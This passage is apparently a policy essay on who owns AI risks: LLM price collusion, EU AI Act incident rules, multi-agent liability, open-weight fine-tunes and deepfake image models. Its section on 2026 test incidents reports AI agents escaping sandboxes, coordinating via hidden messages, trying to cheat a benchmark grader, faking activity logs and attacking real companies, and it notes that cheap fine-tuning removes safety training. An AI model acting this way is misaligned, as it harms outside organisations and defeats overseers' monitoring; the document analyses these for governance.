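The gravest possibilities are still conjecture. A population of agents might have dangerous abilities that none of its members has, or a group of agents might gain lasting control over the registries and reputation systems that others depend on. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed this at scale. Agents are helping to build the infrastructure. A study from the UK AI Security Institute found that signs of AI authorship in one large class of agent tools rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. But a coding agent that writes a tool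 for a programmer is far from taking over a registry. A lasting population of agents that copy themselves beyond their owners' control is also hypothetical, although agents under test did attack outside companies in 2026.

### Pricing algorithms

The best-documented harm comes from software much simpler than AI agents. Pricing algorithms became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices, as no list of adopters was available to the researchers. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36% after adoption, according to Reid and colleagues, although the programs had no explicit way of communicating. Margins in these markets rose only if all the stations had adopted the software, and stations without a local competitor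 saw no increase.

This pattern suggests that the gains came from the interaction between the programs. If the programs had just been better at judging what motorists would pay, a station with no competitors should have gained too. The main weakness is that the economists had to infer which stations used an algorithm, and they may have misclassified some.

Margins can rise in this way without any agreement. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents, earning €80. If one cuts its margin to 7 cents, it sells 1,600 litres a day and earns €112 until the other matches the cut. After that, each sells 1,000 litres again and earns €70. If the competitor takes a week to respond, the first station gains an extra €224, which it loses over about 22 days at the lower margin. If a program responds within fifteen minutes, the gain is about 33 cents and is lost within an hour.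 A program that tries many prices and keeps to the profitable ones can learn not to undercut.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which language models set prices in simulated markets. Prices settled above the competitive level even though the models were not instructed to collude. Small, seemingly innocent changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

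Competition authorities own part of this risk because they have a duty to act against price-fixing. In Germany, petrol stations must also report their price changes to the competition authority's market transparency unit. These reports don't show which stations use an algorithm to set prices, though, and few other retail markets have similar reporting.

The bigger difficulty is that competition authorities have limited legal power to act. EU law prohibits agreements between competitors and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing. But the EU's Court of Justice has long accepted that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. American law on price-fixing likewise requires some kind of agreement. An authority can therefore act if sellers agree to let software align their prices, or if they give confidential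 data to a shared vendor that uses it to guide all their prices. In 2024, the US Justice Department alleged that landlords had shared data in this way with RealPage, whose software recommends rents.

Some competition authorities can act without proving that firms made an agreement. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes even if no firm has broken the law, and Germany's authority has had a similar power since 2023. These authorities could, for example, consider limiting how often petrol stations change their prices. The pricing risk may therefore have an institutional owner in one country but only a partial owner in another.

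Sellers are best placed to see what their own pricing agents do, but they profit from higher prices. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that a marketplace should require every seller to monitor its agents and should itself look for synchronised price changes. That might work well for online retail, but it would not help motorists, because petrol stations don't sell through a common platform.

### Agents and incidents under the EU AI Act

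The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them. The bans on harmful manipulation apply to agents, as do the transparency rules if they interact with people, and high-risk agents will have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission can also consider autonomy and tool use when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. All of these rules apply to individual systems or models. The document does not address harm arising from interactions between different providers' agents, although the AI Office is seeking outside help to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

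The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to the subject. Its safety and security chapter lists a tendency to collude, miscoordinate or conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each provider must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance, and give the people responsible enough money, staff, computing power and information. But all these people work within one provider, so two providers could each appoint someone to own the risk of collusion, and neither person would have access to the other company's logs.

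Incident reports could help authorities notice harm that no provider had foreseen. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. One aim of this requirement is to create an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

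Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the draft guidance assumed one system and one cause. Their examples of what it would miss include the German petrol stations and the stock market crash of May 2010. They also worried about harm that builds up over many events. In a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for its model Claude, so no single task would clearly have been a reportable incident. The paper called for the guidance to mention interactions between systems explicitly and to give users and researchers a way to report incidents themselves.

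The Act may cover more harm from interactions than this criticism suggests. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of harm (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a system that merely contributed to the harm could meet the definition. But somebody has to recognise the contribution. Under the draft, the reporting deadlines start when a causal link to the provider's own system is established, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A provider that has only its own logs may conclude that its agent worked correctly, as both companies in the coffee example would.

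A larger gap, separate from causation, is that Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The critics' leading example, setting petrol prices, is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so it would stay outside the reporting duty even if the Commission adopted all their changes to the guidance. Most purchasing agents would also be exempt.

The final guidance is late. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that reflects the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Latham & Watkins also notes that the draft covers only high-risk systems, not the separate reporting duty for the most advanced general-purpose models.

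Sources also disagree about when the Article 73 reporting duty begins. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka ties it to the postponed dates for the high-risk rules, in December 2027 and August 2028. They probably differ because the article formally applies already but has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply.

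The European Commission has partly met the critics' request for outside reporting by offering one online tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints under the AI Act. These tools may bring an interaction between agents to the AI Office's attention, but they give it no new power to act.

### Liability when three companies' agents interact

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an agent that orders stock, a wholesaler has one that allocates it, and a delivery company has one that plans journeys. Deliveries run a little late one day, so the pharmacy's agent orders extra insulin. The wholesaler's agent treats the bigger order as a rise in demand and reserves more stock for large customers. The delivery company's agent combines the bigger orders into fewer, fuller journeys. This makes deliveries even later, so the pharmacy's agent orders still more. Within days, a small clinic that uses the same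 wholesaler runs out of insulin and a patient falls seriously ill. All three agents had passed their owners' tests and followed their instructions.

If the patient sues for negligence, each company can reply that it tested its own agent sensibly and could not inspect the other two. This defence should weaken as such loops become better known, because a court could then expect a careful company to guard against them, but that would do little for the first few victims.

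Causation may also be a problem. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the loop required all three agents, removing any one would have prevented the shortage, so each company's conduct counts as a cause. But if any two agents would have been enough, each company could truthfully say that the patient would have fallen ill even without its agent. Courts in many countries relax the test in some such cases, for instance by asking whether the defendant materially contributed to the harm. A claimant in negligence must still show that the defendant was at fault.

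The patient would also need evidence from three companies' records, which may not fit together. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities and tamper-evident logs, so that investigators can follow a chain of actions from one company to the next. Better records would help investigators find a decisive mistake, but in the insulin example there may not have been one. Reid and colleagues conclude that such an outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group, and the patient cannot sue a group of agents.

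Under product liability law, the patient would instead have to show that a product was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers software. A court assessing a product must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it, so the law could cover some interactions between agents. The court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive covers injury but not purely financial loss, such as the extra that motorists pay for petrol. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI.

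The three companies could agree in advance how to divide any losses. Reid and colleagues say that a federated agreement should cover, among other things, how liability is allocated and how disputes are settled. Such a contract would not give the patient a claim, and it would not normally limit one the patient already has. Insurance could help the companies pay, though perhaps not for long. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that insurers including AIG and Great American want to exclude liabilities arising from systemic AI risks.

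## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days after OpenAI made this public, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three other organisations during tests. None of the victims had agreed to take part, and some of the models had never been on sale.

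Developers run such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before deciding what safeguards it needs. In a typical exercise, the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. To measure the model's full ability, the developer switches off the filters that stop customers from using it for attacks. Safety then depends on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the model off the open internet.

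### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck left messages for one another and began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. Most already had the correct answer but wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

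The dates below come from that account, from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brings down an internal service; OpenAI opens a security incident and rebuilds the service, then resumes testing |
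| 9 July | Agents break into an application on Modal, a cloud computing platform |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers, gain administrator-level access and copy private data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
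| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. At Modal, the agents took over a customer's application. Modal says its own platform was unaffected, although some news reports suggested wider damage. OpenAI (2026) added in a 28 July update that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

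Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to a 24 July report cited in a letter to OpenAI from a group of American states (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI's later timeline is consistent with this. Its alert came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and was about something else.

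In May, a team at OpenAI saw signs that the agents were communicating, but it did not have the power to stop the tests. The managers who had that power did not realise that the agents were communicating when they handled the outage in early July. OpenAI had also not applied its system for monitoring models' written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI says that the version it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

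### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified six runs, the earliest in April, in which models had attacked three real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the attacks.

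In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials from a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it then stole. In the third, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one.

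Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, supplied by an outside testing firm called Irregular, did have access. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Either could have checked the connection beforehand. Anthropic says it is making its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible because each company might otherwise rely on the other.

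The models were an unreliable last defence. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was not. Only the newest, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

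Mission Local reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident, and that in September Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

### Duties before release

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. They already had a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which under the Code covers a model's whole life, including development. The AI Act also requires them to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident fits injuries and damage to critical infrastructure better than stolen passwords.

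One of OpenAI's two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already commercially available. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company could argue that the Act's exclusion for research models covered it. In any case, the AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes developers report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law arguably did not apply. Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth has three conditions:

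- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
- The incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had hidden anything. According to Mission Local, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes the first condition easier to meet. The second is open to dispute. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena argue that the evaluation was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They consider the third condition the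 hardest to meet because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way, so they would raise the same difficulties.

SB 53 does contain one duty that covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the Cal OES page on the law. The state doesn't receive the full assessments, which developers carry out themselves.

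An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further than SB 53 by requiring annual outside audits of developers' safety practices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The gap was therefore partly deliberate, although Newsom's office says SB 53 was designed to allow updates as threats evolve.

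Laws against hacking apply whether or not a product is on sale. Alston & Bird (2026) note that a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking. OpenAI's researchers wanted the models to hack, but only inside the sandbox, and it is uncertain whether anyone had the intent the crime requires. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the company's legal exposure as an open question. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real harm should be an offence.

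A negligence claim looks easier here than in the insulin example. Hugging Face can name one company whose agents caused the damage, and that company has published a detailed account of what went wrong.

Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that lost the data to notify the people affected. At least two of Anthropic's victims could not have done this for up to three months because they didn't know about the break-ins. The evidence was in Anthropic's test records. Goryachev adds that no federal rule requires an AI company to report an attack by its own agents, and that a pending rule on cyber incidents covers operators of critical infrastructure, not AI developers.

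### Official responses

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI later informed the FBI, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*. On 3 August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack. The tests may show which models need the strongest containment, but the framework does not make anyone responsible for checking the sandboxes.

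On the same day, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said it was "monitoring developments closely", Muvija M reported for Reuters. The office regulates data protection, so it could investigate a leak of personal data, but it is not responsible for the safety of AI tests. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider regulation if its voluntary system of testing models before release no longer protected the public.

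The UK AI Security Institute, which runs those British tests, had the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute has changed its procedures. Its experience suggests that moving dangerous tests from companies to a government laboratory would not by itself make them safe.

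Officials in Brussels said on 31 July that both companies had briefed the European Commission before going public, and said they would see whether to follow up more formally, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Two days later, the AI Office could begin using its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission is also adding 38 people to the office.

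On 26 August the Commission said it had asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety, security and training methods. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. The Commission did not name the companies. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that it left out some developers it had already been in close contact with, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received a request.

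American states have relied on more general laws. In early August a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that had led to the hack. Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke its consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also investigating OpenAI, and a binding agreement with the company gives him influence over it that he does not have over its competitors. He signed the agreement when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and it required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

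OpenAI shut down the research model and paused part of its training of new models. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic has resumed outside cybersecurity testing with additional safeguards.

OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that the investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. That period excluded the warning in May, which matters most for deciding whether the company neglected a risk it knew about.

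### Reporting and supervision

In early August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents. His proposal centres on "agent traces", or records of what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. Benzinga's *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that he also argued that keeping advanced models off the market would not solve the problem, because it had arisen with unreleased models.

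His proposal would be enough if existing law already covered the break-ins and only reporting was missing. This view has some merit, since hacking is illegal, Hugging Face could defend its own systems, and the police and state attorneys general could investigate. The German case also shows the weakness of voluntary disclosure, since about four months passed before Reuters revealed OpenAI's part in it. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI responded that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

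A duty to report attacks would have changed little in July. California's law would have allowed each company 15 days, but OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a day after linking it to its agents, and Anthropic disclosed its three cases six days after finding them. For most of the preceding weeks, neither company had realised there was an attack to report.

A duty to report the first unauthorised internet access might have helped much more, because OpenAI's team saw such access in late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The report would still have had to reach a body able to intervene. Arnold and Llerena warn that information is of little use if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They also want laws to give governments a view of unreleased models as well as deployed ones.

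The evidence therefore better supports the view that no authority was responsible for the safety of internal tests. None of the bodies that responded had the job of checking a sandbox before a test began. In July, the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act. The states that wanted the tests stopped could demand this only after the damage was done, under consumer protection laws.

OpenAI nevertheless resembles the landlord with the loose stair rail, in that it neglected a risk. It could see what its agents were doing and could have switched them off, and negligence law gave it some duty towards outsiders. If it had acted fully on what its staff saw in May, the break-in would probably not have happened. But unlike tenants, who can complain to the council, Hugging Face did not know that the tests were taking place and had no authority to complain to.

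Since 2 August, the AI Office has come close to filling that role for models on the European market. Its authority over a model that never leaves its developer's laboratory depends on how broadly the Office, and eventually the courts, interpret the exclusion for research. No federal agency in the United States has a comparable duty.

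## Fine-tuned versions of open-weight models

OpenAI could have switched off the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but no developer can switch off other people's copies of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

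A fine-tuned copy may also behave quite differently from the model the developer tested.

### From the developer to the user

In August 2024, Black Forest Labs released Flux, a family of open-weight models that generate images from text. A modifier can download Flux, train it further on pictures they choose and upload the result to a hosting site. Two of the largest are Hugging Face and Civitai, which is especially popular for image models. A user can then download the modified version and run it on a home computer.

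| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests, and whatever the hosts publish about downloads | Its future releases |
| Modifier | The training data and the purpose of the change | Its own uploads |
| Host | The files, descriptions, tags and download counts | Uploads to its site and downloads from it |
| User | The images the model produces | Their own use |

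Developers, hosts and modifiers cannot withdraw a copy of a model from someone else's computer, and only the user sees its final output. A developer can supply a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that users can easily disable it. Hosts cannot see how a model is used after someone downloads it. Some kinds of fine-tuning need only a single graphics card, so modifiers can do them without a cloud company.

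Developers can try to control how others use their models by setting terms of use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a page describing the model, and three quarters of the cards contained some safety information. Only 21% of the models had an acceptable use policy. About 61% had a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, which grants such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force. Even when a policy is binding, the developer usually has no practical way to find out who is breaking it.

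Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, distinguish two problems that occur here. An "accountability gap" exists when no identifiable person is responsible for a system, as when a modifier uploads a model under a false name and disappears. An "incapacitation gap" exists when the responsible person is known but can't change or stop the system. Black Forest Labs, for example, can't change or stop the copies of Flux that other people hold.

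### The one-third threshold

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on their providers, so someone who modifies a model takes on those duties only if they count as a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, a modifier becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission will judge this case by case. It will generally presume a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

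Engineers commonly estimate the number of arithmetic operations in training a language model as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the estimates are:

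| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tune on 150,000 tokens | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10⁵) | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ |

The fine-tune is about 33 million times below the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in all three rows, so only the amount of training text determines whether the modifier reaches the threshold. The modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, or about 33 million novels at roughly 150,000 tokens each.

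A fine-tune this small can still change a model's behaviour because the original training has already taught the model grammar, facts, programming and much else. Further training can change which of these abilities the model uses, and when, without teaching them again. A model trained on millions of pages about medicine may need only a few hundred discharge letters to start writing in a hospital's style. Safety training works in the same way, mostly teaching a model to decline requests it could otherwise answer. The number of operations used in training is therefore a poor guide to how much the behaviour changed.

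*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The Centre for Future Generations reports research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through seemingly harmless changes, and standard tests often did not detect this. A hospital could therefore end up with a less safe model without knowing it.

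The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* explains that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. A high threshold is also practical, because if every modifier counted as a provider, the AI Office would have far more providers than it could oversee. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and many of them were modified versions of others.

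Because of this choice, the threshold does not identify which changes are dangerous. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, report in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the AI Office acknowledged the threshold's limitations after a public consultation. It may miss changes that need little computing power but substantially alter a model's risks. It is also hard to apply if the original developer hasn't published how much computing power it used.

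### Who is responsible below the threshold

Lawyers disagree about who is responsible under the AI Act when a small fine-tune turns out to be dangerous. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle the question. It infers that the original provider probably remains responsible unless the modifier markets the new version under its own name. But the original provider may not know the fine-tune exists, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report their changes to it.

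Orrick's remedy is a contract in which the customer agrees to report modifications, allow audits and pay any resulting fines. That could work well between a model developer and a bank, but it is hard to imagine with millions of anonymous downloaders. A developer that attaches too many conditions can also lose the Act's exemptions for free and open-source models, although the Commission allows some licence terms that restrict dangerous uses.

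Endal and colleagues leave more room for holding the modifier responsible. They argue that one third is only an indication, so a much smaller change could still count as significant if it clearly altered the model's behaviour or risks. They cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who include fine-tuning among the modifications that can be substantial. In the Commission's FAQ, by contrast, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

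Gomes believes that in practice nobody is responsible, because the modifications that matter most are too small for regulators to see.

Making the modifier responsible is the most sensible of these options, because the modifier knows what the change was for and can decide not to publish it. But a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new training data. That may help the next company that uses the model, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a harmful one.

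The original developer's duties may also be light. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model in the example took 6.3 × 10²⁴. Its developer doesn't have to assess systemic risks unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model. If the developer releases it under a free and open-source licence, the main remaining duties are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The dispute matters much more for models above 10²⁵, because a new model made from one of these is also presumed to pose systemic risk.

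Other rules, including product liability law, may apply to whoever puts the fine-tune into a finished product, though product liability law has its own exemption for open-source software. These rules apply only when there is a product and a business behind it, and many fine-tunes have neither.

### Image models of real people

The best-documented harm from fine-tuned open-weight models comes from versions made to produce deepfake pictures of a particular person. Deepfakes are realistic synthetic images, videos or recordings of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied how many such models were publicly available.

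Most of these versions use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, if one part of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million, LoRA can represent the change to it as the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together these hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The person modifying the model trains and shares only the narrow tables, and users apply them to a copy of the base model. Artists use the same method to give a model a drawing style, and companies use it to teach a model about their products.

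Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Together, these had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. According to the descriptions and online guides the researchers read, someone might need as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a good home computer to make such a model.

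Half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such a model had uploaded just one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Money seems to have been a minor motive, at least on the site, since all the models together had earned their creators roughly $1,500 in tips.

The researchers then examined 15,349 versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion, another open-weight family, and judged from names and descriptions which were meant to depict real people. They found about 2,080, some 1,880 of them on Civitai and 200 on Hugging Face. Of these, 96% were of women. The number of new models on Civitai jumped when Flux came out. In December 2024, the last month of the data, 44% of the LoRA versions of Flux were of identifiable people.

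It is harder to tell how many of these models people used for sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and very few had openly sexual tags, which would have broken the site's rules. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produced. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures. The study also could not count models that people kept to themselves or shared privately.

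Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the misuse of AI for non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### Hosts and payment companies as regulators

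Until recently, the hosting sites' rules mattered most for these models. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the explicit consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the model pages they examined, so all roughly 200 models there probably broke this rule. Hugging Face lets users report models but seems to have waited for them to do so.

Civitai's rules had a gap similar to those in legislation. The site prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but not models that could make them. A modifier could therefore upload a model of an actress as long as the sample pictures showed her fully dressed. Civitai was much stricter about children, and could evidently find and remove models when it decided to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models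 for producing realistic images of minors.

In May 2025, after the period covered by the study's data, Civitai announced that it would remove models of real people, including adults. It had lost its card-payment service and said that new payment companies required the removal before they would continue talks. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Users soon copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face.

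Payment companies thus achieved something that no public authority had. They have great power over a site that needs their services, and can use it within days, without a hearing or appeal. But they act to protect their own business from legal trouble and bad publicity, and nobody has given them a duty to protect the people in the pictures. They may lose interest when the publicity fades, or drop lawful sites that embarrass them. They also have no power over people who share models for free.

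Hosts come closer to owning the risk, since they can see and remove the models. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires them to have a procedure for acting on notices about illegal content. But someone has to send the notice, and a woman with 10,000 followers is unlikely to know that a model of her exists. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts should ask for evidence of consent before they publish a model of a real person. The modifier, who is the only one likely to know whether there was consent, would then have to provide that evidence.

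### The EU ban of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to prohibit AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed this ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced it in March 2026 and the Parliament added a similar one. Support had grown after users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real people. *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the countries in favour by early February. The Oxford study had been public for months by then. Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons would predict this delay, followed by quick action once a scandal made inaction politically damaging.

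The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans placing a system on the market in two situations. In one, producing such material is what the system is for. In the other, three conditions apply together:

- The system's design, training or abilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result.
- Users can get this result "without requiring significant technical modification".
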